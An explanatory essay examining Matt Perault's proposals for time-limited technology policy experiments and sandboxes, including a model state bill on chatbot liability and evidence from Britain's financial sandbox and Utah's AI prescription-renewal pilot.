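# Matt Perault on AI regulation: policy experiments, sandboxes and evidence of harm

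## Who is Matt Perault, and why does he want technology rules to be tested first?

Matt Perault is a US technology-policy specialist who heads artificial intelligence policy at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm. Since 2022 he has argued that lawmakers know too little about what technology rules do in practice to make them permanent. He wants lawmakers to try a rule for a limited time, collect data, and then decide what to keep.

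He studied law at Harvard and public policy at Duke, and joined Facebook around 2011. He was a director of public policy there when he spoke for the company before a House antitrust subcommittee in July 2019 (*Testimony of Matt Perault*, 2019). He then became director of Duke's new Center on Science & Technology Policy (Competition Policy International, *Duke launches center to explore science and technology policy*). In April 2022 he opened the Center on Technology Policy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). Axios reported his move to a16z on December 6, 2024 (*Tech Policy*, 2024). By then the center had moved to New York University, where he became a senior fellow. In October 2026 a16z still listed him as its head of AI policy and a contributing editor at Lawfare, a website on law and security that published his first full statement of the argument.

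Technology companies helped to pay for the UNC center. In *New Carolina center to craft public policy for a better internet*, UNC-Chapel Hill listed Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Zoom as funders, along with a Cisco research fund and the Knight, Charles Koch and Tides foundations. The center said in *About the Center on Technology Policy* that funders had no say in the substance of its work and that it took no money tied to promised policy positions. The funding doesn't make his argument wrong, but it matters when he asks for legal protection for companies that join a trial, since Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are among the companies he proposes as participants.

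### The terms

An ex ante rule is a legal duty that applies before any harm has occurred. For example, the state makes people pass a test to get a driving licence, even if they would never have crashed, whereas liability for a crash applies only after it happens.

A policy experiment is a controlled, time-limited trial that a government runs to learn a new rule's effects before applying it generally. In *Experimenting with experimentation* (2024), Perault and J. Scott Babwah Brennen, who was his colleague at the UNC center, give the example of Los Angeles, which in March 2022 began paying 3,200 residents below the poverty line $1,000 a month for a year. In a regulatory sandbox, by contrast, a firm tests a new product under supervision while the regulator relaxes some existing rules. In the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016, firms try new financial products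 on real customers. The authority can waive or modify one of its own rules for the test, but it cannot waive national law.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If a state required age checks on social media until 2029, the requirement would lapse then unless legislators voted to extend it. Cost-benefit analysis is a structured estimate of a rule's costs and benefits compared with those of the alternatives. For a rule on labelling online advertisements, an analyst might weigh the platforms' design costs and lost clicks against the number of people who stop mistaking advertisements for ordinary posts, then repeat the comparison for a different label and for no label.

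### Why bills stall

Perault wrote the Lawfare essay *A Road Map for Tech Policy Experimentation* with Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona. Perault and Woods (2022) begin by saying that nobody can know in advance whether a privacy law will help small competitors or entrench the largest firms, or whether limits on mergers will help or hurt start-ups. Without data, they argue, each side exaggerates. Supporters of a bill claim it has no downsides, while opponents predict that it will break the internet, and legislators have no good way to tell who is right.

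The difficulty of revising laws makes this worse. If Congress takes up a subject only once in a generation, supporters of reform have reason to put everything they want into the one bill that might pass. Opponents expect to live under that bill for decades, so they have reason to fight it as a catastrophe, and compromise fails. Perault and Woods conclude that federal technology regulation was almost the same in 2022 as it had been 20 years earlier.

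In 2024 Babwah Brennen and Perault called these two obstacles "uncertainty and permanence." Their example of uncertainty was a set of antitrust bills in the previous Congress. Companies claimed the bills would damage American competitiveness, and legislators struggled to refute the claim. For permanence, they cited SESTA-FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking that ended up harming sex workers. Despite heavy criticism of the law, they saw little chance that Congress would amend or repeal it.

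Perault sees experiments as a way to get laws passed. A trial limits the consequences of being wrong, so more legislators can support it, and the data should make the eventual law better. In *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice*, Perault and Babwah Brennen say they want experiments both to improve the substance of reform and to speed it up. They add a legal benefit in the Brookings paper. A federal judge blocked California's online child safety law partly because the state could not show that its provisions would protect children, and trial data might supply that kind of proof. Near the end of the 2022 essay, Perault and Woods write that policymakers "must make sure" a new regime will improve users' welfare before adopting it. Few laws could meet that standard, so an opponent of regulation could quote the sentence alone to argue against new rules, but in the context of the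 essay it is a call to start testing.

Uncertainty and permanence don't seem to fully explain the standstill, because state legislatures face both and still legislate constantly. NYU's CSMaP, on its page *Scott Babwah Brennen*, counts 345 technology laws across 48 states in 2025. The standstill is in Congress, which also faces obstacles that trials would not remove. Babwah Brennen and Perault list the Senate filibuster, the First Amendment, opponents' advocacy campaigns and political division. So the claim that experiments would produce better-informed laws looks stronger than the claim that they would get Congress to act.

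### What a trial would need

Perault and Woods set four requirements.

The first is data. To find out how well Virginia's privacy law protects residents, or how it affects innovation in the state, researchers need information that companies hold. Perault and Woods want participants in a trial to share that information, and a trusted third party to monitor the trial and then recommend whether to continue it. They would also protect researchers from retaliation, and platforms from privacy claims over sharing the data. Government could also produce evidence. Federal agencies routinely analyse the costs and benefits of their rules, but Congress mostly gets an estimate of how a bill will affect the federal budget. Perault and Woods would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, publish full cost-benefit analyses of the most important technology bills. They think these analyses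 should inform decisions about a bill but not determine them.

Perault and Woods also propose limiting participants' liability. Carmakers such as Tesla hold self-driving data that regulators could learn from, but they have little reason to share it if it may be used as evidence against them. A safe harbour would promise that taking part will not expose a company to legal action during the trial. In a weaker version, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would hold workshops and commit to using what it hears only for non-binding guidance. The incentive problem is real, but a safe harbour shifts risk from the company to someone else, and Perault and Woods do not say what a user would be owed if a trial went wrong.

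The third requirement is a scientific design, with a clear hypothesis and, where possible, random assignment and replication. Innovation Growth Lab's *Policy experimentation* explains random assignment as allocation by lottery. Because chance decides who gets the new rule, the two groups should be alike in every other way that matters, and any difference in their results is probably due to the rule. Governments have run such trials on a large scale. In 1985, Tennessee began one in which 79 schools randomly assigned pupils and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils, regular classes, or regular classes with an aide.

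Last, a trial should be limited in time and scope, and its designers should expect to revise the rule and test again. Perault and Woods complain that legislatures go straight to the final product, whereas software companies release a beta version and fix it. If California's privacy law turned out to suppress venture capital investment, they write, the state would have no mechanism for revisiting it in light of its effects. That overstates the problem a little, since California's voters amended the law by ballot in 2020, but the state has no fixed date on which someone must review the results.

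The essay's main example is the labelling of online advertisements. If the FTC were considering guidance on labels, it could work with Alphabet, Meta, Snap and Reddit to run short experiments, survey users afterwards to learn which labels work best, and give the platforms a safe harbour during the tests. Perault and Woods don't specify the details, but their requirements suggest that each platform would show randomly chosen users either the existing label or one of several alternatives for a few weeks. The survey would ask which items people had recognised as advertisements. The FTC would then compare the groups, drop the labels that worked poorly and perhaps run the test again.

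It's a good example, but an easy one to test, because a label acts on one user at a time, within seconds, and the platform can vary it at almost no cost. The questions that open the essay are harder to test. Whether merger limits help start-ups depends on what happens across a whole market over many years, and nobody can assign half of a national market to a different merger law. A privacy rule falls between the two. A state could randomise some of its features, but its effect on investment would take years to appear and would spill over onto companies outside the trial. Even for labels, a trial with volunteers under a safe harbour shows how a label performs, but not how a labelling law performs once reluctant companies have to obey it.

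Scott Wallsten, an economist, criticizes the time limit more directly. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End*, he argues that a trial creates interest groups faster than it creates evidence, because firms invest under the temporary rules and then fight to keep them. His example is a band of radio spectrum that the Federal Communications Commission opened to shared use, which commissioners described as an experiment. More than a decade later, the parties still could not agree on how to measure success, and users who had invested warned the commission not to change the rules. Wallsten acknowledges that some trials do end, mostly those that nobody came to depend on. He proposes settling the decision rule, the exit terms and the burden of proof before a trial begins, though he doubts that politicians can make such promises binding. Perault and Woods ask for a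 reviewer who recommends continuing or stopping, but their plan doesn't oblige anyone to follow the recommendation. That hardly matters for advertising labels, because nobody builds a business on a trial label, but it matters much more for trials that let firms launch new products.

### Why politicians avoid experiments

Perault and Woods give three reasons why technology rules are rarely tested first: politicians fear backing an experiment that fails, testing rules on privacy or speech may strike people as reckless or unethical, and data-driven policy has never won many votes.

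Later research supports part of this. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) found that policymakers were too optimistic about a programme at first, corrected their views when they saw the evidence, and then wanted fewer experiments. The US public still supported policy experiments after disappointing results, but lost trust in the competence and integrity of the institutions that had run them. Politicians who fear being blamed for disappointing results therefore seem to be right about how the public reacts.

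### Consent

Perault and Woods reply that ethical concerns have not stopped experiments in medicine, where lives are at stake, and that the harms of inaction should trouble people as much as the harms of a trial.

Medical trials are acceptable mainly because doctors generally ask for patients' consent first, and the comparison leaves this out. Residents of a city that is testing a new rule usually cannot refuse it, and Babwah Brennen and Perault conceded in 2024 that it may not be feasible for every member of the public to consent. Asking for consent can also make the results less reliable. Finland made its basic income trial compulsory because volunteers would have skewed the sample. Some governments have gone ahead anyway. Mexico tested a health insurance programme by randomising 74 matched pairs of health-facility areas, and *Unnatural experiments* (BMJ, 2019) noted that the published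 study does not refer to informed consent or ethics committee review.

In *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, MacKay and Chakrabarti offer a better defence, which does not rely on medicine. They begin from the purpose of consent, which is to protect a person's right to run their own life. A surgeon who operates without permission violates that right, but a legitimate government can change welfare policy without violating it, even if some residents object, because individuals have no veto over legislation. If the government may impose a policy on everyone without asking each person, it does no extra wrong by imposing it on some of them to learn whether it works. MacKay and Chakrabarti set two conditions. The institution running or authorising the trial must have the authority to make policy in that area, and the data collection must not itself infringe people's autonomy.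 For regulations in the real world, they add a third condition, that investigators may skip consent only where obtaining it is impracticable.

The condition on data is the one that creates a problem for Perault and Woods, because their first requirement is that platforms share detailed information. A city might be entitled to test a rule on its residents but still need their permission to study their private messages.

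Random assignment raises a separate problem of fairness, because it also decides who gets benefits. In 2010 New York City randomly assigned people at risk of homelessness to receive help from a prevention programme or go without it. *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* opens with this case, which drew public criticism at the time. MacKay and Chakrabarti respond with a principle called "policy equipoise", under which a government may randomise only if experts reasonably disagree about whether each version on trial is better or worse for people than the policy they are entitled to. A trial of two advertising labels easily meets this condition, but a sandbox that suspends a consumer protection meets it only if experts seriously doubt that the protection helps users.

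## How would his policy experiments work in practice?

In January 2024, Perault and Babwah Brennen published a paper with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and four accompanying draft state laws on Lawfare. In the paper, they combine the policy experiment, which tests a new rule on existing products, with the sandbox, which tests a new product. In their hybrid, the policy product trial (PPT), a government tests a new rule and new products together.

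Babwah Brennen and Perault designed the hybrid for technologies like chatbots, where both the product and the law are still changing. If legislators wait for the product to settle, firms build it without knowing the rules, but a rule fixed earlier may not suit the product people end up using. The pair also think sandboxes work best in heavily regulated sectors such as finance, where there are plenty of rules to relax, whereas a PPT could work in any sector.

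A PPT has four components. First, it covers a single policy and product idea for a limited time. Second, it changes the law while firms try out new products. Third, an audit committee oversees the trial, collects data on how the products perform and what compliance costs, and publishes annual reports and final recommendations. Fourth, firms have three incentives to join: relief from some existing rules, regular contact with regulators who can advise them on compliance, and a chance to influence the eventual law by showing how its provisions affect their products.

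### The four bills

Perault and Babwah Brennen wrote the bills for states because states had taken the lead on technology law.

- The Combatting Online Violence Sandbox Act would let platforms share data about users they had suspended for violent or extremist content, and test new ways of finding and removing such material.
- The Choose Your Content Moderation Act is a sandbox for tools that let users decide what they see, such as more political posts or a weaker spam filter.
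- The Age Assurance Certification Experiment Act is a policy experiment in which a state would offer voluntary certificates to systems that check users' ages.
- The Generative Artificial Intelligence Liability Experiment Act is a PPT on who should be liable for what a chatbot writes.

### Section 230 and chatbots

The generative AI bill responds to a gap in Section 230, a 1996 federal law. The Congressional Research Service describes the law as an immunity for publishing another person's content online. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally can't sue Facebook.

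Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT*, explains that judges grant immunity under *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) only if three conditions are met: the defendant is a provider or user of an interactive computer service, such as a website; the plaintiff is trying to hold it liable as a publisher or speaker; and someone else provided the content. The Act defines an "information content provider" as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content.

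Perault expected chatbot companies to fail on the question of who provided the content. Twitter did not write its users' tweets, and most Google results point to existing pages, but a chatbot drafts its own answer. He allowed for exceptions, such as a company that uses a language model only to rank search results.

Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) took the opposite view. One court has since leaned towards Perault's view. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI advertising tool to produce fraudulent advertisements. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because the tool had allegedly generated some of the false statements. The same day, the judge dismissed a companion case whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements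 (Goldman 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). *Bouck* failed in June because federal law on securities suits barred the claims.

That is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations about an advertising tool, so it doesn't settle the law on chatbots. Villanueva (2026) found in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* that no court had yet set a clear rule for a platform whose own chatbot tells users whether a post is genuine.

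Perault thought Section 230 did not cover chatbots, but he worried that companies facing lawsuits across the country would restrict their chatbots or withdraw them from some states. He thought start-ups would suffer most because they cannot pay for lawyers as Google and Microsoft can. He suggested a separate law giving language models narrow immunity for two years while audit committees studied what they produced, though he doubted that Congress would pass it. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, agreed with his reading of Section 230 but replied that nobody had justified a liability shield for language models. A policy experiment might help establish how far liability would hold back useful products and how much harm it would prevent.

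### The "solely responsible" test

In the trial that Babwah Brennen and Perault describe, a company would have legal protection for what its model generates in response to a prompt, unless a plaintiff showed that the company was solely responsible for the content. Their example is a hallucination in which the model produces a false, defamatory statement.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a list of local dentists, and the answer includes a made-up fraud conviction for one of them. The user contributed nothing to the false claim, so the dentist could sue the company. If the user had asked for a post accusing the dentist of fraud, the user would share responsibility, and the company would have protection. The test would probably have helped Meta in *Bouck*, where the judge treated the advertising text as Meta's creation even though the scammers' instructions had inspired it.

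The line is harder to draw if the user asks what crimes the dentist has committed and the chatbot makes one up, because the question invited an accusation. Since every answer follows some prompt, a company could argue that it is never solely responsible.

Perault's earlier reading of similar wording shows how uncertain its effect is. In 2023 he considered narrowing Section 230's definition to those responsible "in whole" for content, and concluded that this would immunise language models when they generated illegal content in response to a prompt. A year later, he and Babwah Brennen expected the very similar phrase "solely responsible" to leave companies liable for hallucinations. They acknowledge that the line is a fine one and want the trial to test whether it works in practice.

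### A chatbot company goes through the trial

If a state passed the bill, a start-up that wanted to test a chatbot that answers questions about local businesses would apply to the state's Department of Commerce and pay a non-refundable fee of $1,000. It would need a separate application for each further product or feature.

Much of the application is a risk plan. Larkspur has to describe the harms its chatbot might cause, including privacy violations and harm to vulnerable groups, and explain how it will reduce them. It also has to state what data it will track, how it will judge whether the test succeeded, and how it will protect users if the test fails. Larkspur might say its main risk is that the chatbot will invent accusations, and promise to check any claim about a crime against court records.

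The department has 60 days to decide, unless both sides agree to take longer. It needs the approval of each state agency that regulates this kind of business. It must also consider whether a competitor has already taken part, although the bill doesn't specify whether that should help or hurt the application. The department can refuse for any reason, as long as it explains the refusal in writing.

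Once admitted, Larkspur has 12 months to test its chatbot. During that time it gets relief from enforcement of state publisher liability, consumer protection, privacy and antitrust laws, but only for this chatbot. Before launch, Larkspur has to tell users that the product is a temporary test, that it may expose them to risk, that the state does not endorse it, and how to complain. The bill requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice but accepts a statement in the terms of service or on a public blog, so Larkspur could comply with a notice that hardly anyone reads.

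An 11-member audit committee monitors the programme. The legislature, state agencies, universities, industry and technology nonprofits each get at least two seats. Larkspur must report to the committee within 12 months of starting and again within six months of finishing. The committee can ask for more records, and Larkspur has 10 days to object. The department can end the test at any time, for instance if Larkspur withholds data or the chatbot causes undue harm.

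If Larkspur wants to continue, it must ask at least 30 days before the year ends, and the department can add up to 12 months. The law expires four years after enactment unless the legislature extends it for a finite period.

### Problems in the drafting

The bill has a serious gap because the clause that grants relief doesn't contain the "solely responsible" test, which appears only in the statement of purpose at the top. A court might use that statement to interpret an unclear clause, but it would be a weak basis for a new liability rule. The statement also refers to liability for the speech of a platform's users, which Section 230 already covers, although the trial is supposed to be about the model's own output.

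The relief doesn't clearly cover private lawsuits either. It applies to "any enforcement action", and the notice to users must warn them that Larkspur is not immune from civil liability for losses or damages. If the chatbot invented the dentist's conviction, state officials would take no action against Larkspur, but the dentist could apparently still sue. The dentist could apparently also sue over the accusation a user had requested, even though the test was supposed to protect the company in that case.

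This matters because important early chatbot cases are private suits. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, discusses two of them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed claims about a chatbot's allegedly harmful interactions with a minor to proceed. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users. Neither result depended on Section 230.

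Read literally, the bill would pause state enforcement without testing the new liability rule. A legislature could put the test into the relief clause and extend the relief to private suits, but injured users would then lose a right they keep under the current text. Even with these changes, the relief might not cover a case like *Garcia*, which concerned the chatbot's design and the company's duty of care.

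There are smaller mismatches between the bills and the descriptions that Perault and Babwah Brennen give of them in the paper and on Lawfare.

| Subject | Authors' description | Text of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee's reports, generative AI trial | Two a year | One a year |
| Company's interim report, generative AI trial | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
| Grounds for withholding data, generative AI trial | Privacy, proprietary technology or other laws | A significant threat to privacy or security |
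| Length of the two sandboxes and the age-check experiment | Two years in the Brookings paper | Four years |
| Enforcement relief for certified age-check systems | Yes, in the Brookings paper | None |

The bill is stricter than the summary about withholding data, but its later deadline for the interim report weakens oversight. Larkspur has to request an extension by the end of month 11, but its report isn't due until month 12, so the department may have to decide on the extension without the report. The law would also expire after four years. A company admitted late in the fourth year would still be running its test at that point, and the bill has no rule for what would then happen to its relief or its final report.

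Babwah Brennen and Perault present these model bills as a starting point for debate, and a legislature would presumably revise them. But the missing test is central to the trial's purpose, so a state that copied the text unchanged would not be running the experiment they describe.

### What such a trial could show

In 2022 Perault and Woods asked for policy experiments with shared data, limited liability, scientific design and a time limit. The generative AI bill provides for data sharing, a time limit and some relief from liability. It falls well short on scientific design, because companies volunteer and the bill does not require a hypothesis, a control group or random assignment.

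The bill doesn't require anyone to collect matching data from companies outside the trial. If ten companies joined and the state received 400 complaints about their chatbots, nobody could tell whether the relief had made things worse. The volunteers might also differ from other companies. Careful companies might join because they have little to hide, or companies with legal problems might join for the relief.

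Regulators could still learn from the trial whether companies want the relief enough to apply, what they launch once they have it, what users complain about, and how to audit a chatbot. Babwah Brennen and Perault point out that many people agree AI systems need audits, but that it is far less clear how to do them. They want the committee to report the difficulties it meets. Even without a control group, a committee that spent a year requesting records from Larkspur would learn which records were worth having.

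But the trial couldn't show whether legal protection had led a company to build something useful or had caused more harm. A state could get better evidence by choosing participants by lottery from qualified applicants and collecting the same data from those not selected. With only a handful of companies, though, one unusually good or bad chatbot could determine the result. Randomising users within a company would not help much, because liability mainly affects decisions about the whole product, such as whether to launch it.

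A one- or two-year experiment may also be too short to learn how courts would apply the "solely responsible" test. *Walters* began in 2023, and the court did not rule until May 2025.

The bill also doesn't define what would count as success when the four years are up. Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute says a trial will almost certainly continue if someone has to prove failure to stop it. The expiry date helps with this problem, because the programme ends if the legislature does nothing. But participants could lobby for an extension, and legislators would have no agreed measure for judging their case.

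### How the authors answer critics

Babwah Brennen and Perault concede that a PPT can weaken consumer protection in the short term. They reply that testing anything new involves some risk, that a supervised trial is a safer way to take it, and that consumers will benefit later from better laws. The argument is reasonable if supervision is strong and users know what they are joining. A notice in the terms of service doesn't ensure that users know, and it wouldn't reach the dentist in the example, who never used the chatbot.

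Babwah Brennen and Perault also consider regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Some critics want regulators kept strictly separate from technology companies. The two think regulators need regular contact with companies to understand new technology, and they rely on transparency to guard against capture. The generative AI bill provides less transparency than their argument requires. The committee must send its annual report to the legislature but doesn't have to publish it, and any extra records it obtains from companies stay confidential.

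One objection is that a pilot may not predict what happens at full scale. They accept that the information will be incomplete but consider it better than none. That seems right as long as legislators treat the results as incomplete, but a company could present a year without a scandal as proof that the relief was safe.

There is no sign that any legislature has introduced the generative AI bill, and it is unclear whether any state took up the other three. Legislators have proposed different liability shields for AI companies. The Independent reported on a 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming that would protect AI developers from liability for their software's mistakes if they disclosed how their systems work. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes a bill, introduced in February 2026, that covers disasters that kill or seriously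 injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage.

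## Have sandboxes and expiring rules worked where they were tried?

Sandboxes seem to have helped some firms, but there is little evidence that they improve regulation or benefit the public. The best data come from Britain, where firms in the financial sandbox raised more money than similar firms outside it. AI sandboxes are too new to have produced comparable data, although Utah has begun to publish early results.

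### Fundraising in the British sandbox

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) admitted financial technology start-ups to its sandbox in groups, usually for six months of testing. Each firm had a case officer who helped design the test and explained which rules applied.

Babwah Brennen and Perault's evidence that this helped firms comes from *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), which tracked fundraising from 2014 to mid-2019 and made two comparisons. The first used 56 firms that entered the sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, and compared those already admitted with those that would get in later. This removes some of the difference between firms good enough to be admitted and everyone else. The second matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 outsiders of similar age, industry and location.

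Both produced nearly the same result. After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than the comparison firms. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, against an average of 6.1%, which is the source of the often-quoted 50% increase. The gain appeared quickly and faded after about two years. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

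In most quarters a firm raised nothing, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the 15% figure depends partly on whether the data are in dollars or millions of dollars. They got similar results with methods that treat zeros differently, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

Another study of the same sandbox, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022), found no such gain. It paired each participant with a start-up founded in the same industry and year. Participants were bigger, averaging 22 employees to the other start-ups' 11, and raised money in 17% of quarters, compared with 13% for the others. But they did no better after entering the sandbox than before. Hellmann and his co-authors conclude that the sandbox mainly selected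 stronger companies. Their fundraising comparison had only 38 pairs, so it could have missed a real gain, and they say that differences in statistical method may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

Hellmann and colleagues did find a benefit for other firms. When a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. One possible reason is that newcomers can copy an arrangement the FCA has already accepted. The timing fits that explanation, though companies may apply to a sandbox when their industry is about to grow anyway.

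### Do regulators learn from them?

None of this shows whether the FCA wrote better rules as a result. That is law professor Hilary Allen's main complaint in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a review of the first decade of sandboxes. She argues that researchers have measured funding and patents, which don't show the quality of regulation or whether anyone besides the firms gained.

She also doubts that sandboxes are a good way for regulators to learn. Firms don't need to apply if their products already comply with the law or if they claim the law doesn't cover them, so regulators see an unrepresentative sample of the market. A regulator that has chosen a firm and spent months advising it may also want it to succeed. Allen calls this a form of regulatory capture and worries that the regulator will be slow to share bad news with other agencies.

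Sandboxes are also expensive. Allen cites a 2019 report by a United Nations financial inclusion office and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had badly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. The report also found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandboxes without a live test. Many financial regulators already run advice offices, which answer firms' questions without relaxing any rules.

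The funding study somewhat supports the case for advice offices. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms gained less from the sandbox if their chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that much of the value came from the case officer's guidance. If so, a regulator could give firms most of the benefit without suspending protections for their customers.

Part of Allen's case against AI sandboxes is now out of date. She doubted that generative AI was useful enough to justify the risk, and gave the example of a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". By March 2026, several medical AI systems had scored 100% on the US medical licensing exam, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026). Her criticism of what regulators learn from sandboxes doesn't depend on how good the products are.

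### Do they protect the public?

Cornelli and colleagues did not measure whether customers got better products, lost money or paid less. They wrote that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. In its own 2017 review, the FCA counted consumer protection as a success, partly because it had worked with firms on tailor-made safeguards, but this does not show that the safeguards worked.

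Research on Canada's sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms suggests that sandboxes may not always work. Allen reports that Douglas Sarro, another law professor, found that regulators there tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one from ordinary securities trading, or after it had harmed enough people to attract public attention.

Other critics accuse regulators of using sandboxes for "riskwashing", or making a product seem safer by checking it only for show. Brown and Piroska made this charge against the British sandbox. Babwah Brennen and Perault report it and also cite interviews by the consultancy Deloitte, in which some participants thought consumers might take sandbox membership as a mark of quality.

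The funding results make the charge more troubling. Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helped firms partly because investors took admission as a sign that a firm was sound. Customers may read admission the same way, even though the regulator has only agreed to let the firm run a test. Unlike investors, most customers can't hire lawyers to look further. Nobody seems to have measured how often customers are misled, so harm from riskwashing is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated.

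### Low take-up and a federal failure

A more basic problem for many US sandboxes is that few firms join. According to Babwah Brennen and Perault, Nevada's business department in 2022 blamed low participation around the country on the pandemic, regulators' concerns about would-be participants, and applicants' doubts about whether joining was worth it. Numbers were also small when an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Allen reports that 38 applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. Regulators can learn very little about a rule from a programme with two participants.

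The main federal attempt ran into legal and political opposition. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, proposed a sandbox and looser terms for its no-action letters. In these letters, the agency says it won't recommend enforcement against a company for a particular practice. A coalition of 21 state attorneys general, led by New York's, objected that the sandbox would claim to protect companies from state enforcement and private lawsuits as well as from the CFPB. They argued that the agency had no power to grant such sweeping immunity without formal rulemaking. Eighty consumer, civil rights and other groups also opposed the plan.

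The CFPB adopted the policies that year anyway. They expired in September 2022, and the agency's new leadership under President Biden decided not to renew them. The agency said the policies had not advanced their stated aim of encouraging innovation that benefits consumers, and had fallen short on transparency and on involving outside groups.

The objection matters for Perault's proposals because he also wants to use legal protection to attract companies. An agency can promise not to bring its own cases, but it has much weaker authority to stop others from bringing theirs. A legislature has more power to do that, which is one reason to set up a policy trial by statute, as he and Babwah Brennen suggest.

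### Utah's AI sandbox

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. The office can sign an agreement with a company to relax a particular state rule for one product, if the agency in charge of that rule also signs.

The first agreement went to ElizaChat, a mental wellness app that schools can offer to teenagers. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance Models* lists the next two as Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, and Doctronic, which renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* names four more companies. Legion Health and August AI also handle refills, Expect Fitness provides physical therapy, and Nolla Health can diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported the acne pilot in October,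 along with new pilots for refills and pelvic floor therapy.

Doctronic, which uses AI to renew prescriptions, is the most closely watched case. According to Stanford's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as it follows a contract with safety and privacy terms. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. In the first phase, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to a pharmacist. In the second, the AI can send renewals directly to the pharmacist.

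Early results are encouraging but limited. About three months in, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. It had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of the measurements for later phases.

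Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They disagreed with about one in 11, and in the second phase no doctor would have checked those renewals in advance. It's hard to say how bad that is without knowing how often two doctors would disagree about the same requests. For comparison, Utah requires at least 95% agreement before the acne system can move to lighter review. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

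In April, Utah's medical licensing board demanded an immediate shutdown of the programme, which its members said had blindsided them (Medical Economics, 2026). The office refused in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), saying that doctors were still reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what happens when the review ends.

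The office has since tightened the terms. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to qualify for the second phase, and now needs 250 in each group of medicines. The office also removed two drugs from the list, and the board has set up a working group to comment on new proposals. These changes are the clearest sign that Utah's regulators are learning from a live trial, although so far they have used what they learned to improve only the trial, not the underlying law.

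Laws that changed because of a pilot are harder to find. The office lists five laws it has supported, including a 2025 law that limits how mental health chatbots use personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The office had studied AI in mental health and sent recommendations to legislators, but it doesn't credit the ElizaChat agreement, or any other, with producing a law. If the 2025 law resulted mainly from that study, it fits Allen's view that regulators can learn a good deal without suspending rules.

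Utah's agreements also test Perault's idea that companies need legal protection before they will take part, because they cover only enforcement by state agencies. Patients can still sue for malpractice, and the prescribing companies must carry insurance or set money aside to cover claims. At least seven companies signed up anyway, but they had a strong reason to, since state rules would otherwise have stood in the way of their products. A company with an ordinary chatbot can already launch it, so it would have much less reason to accept the same offer. Utah's success in recruiting companies may therefore not carry over to the generative AI trial that Perault and Babwah Brennen designed.

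Even in medicine, a state can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), noted that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it would not intervene. The pilots depend partly on that restraint. The Foundation for American Innovation likes Utah's approach but warns that company-by-company agreements risk favouritism and take a lot of paperwork. It wants states to move towards waivers for any company that meets a performance standard.

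### Texas, Europe and the SANDBOX Act

Texas also has an AI sandbox. Its law took effect in January 2026 and allows tests of up to three years, so no test could have run the full three years by the end of 2026.

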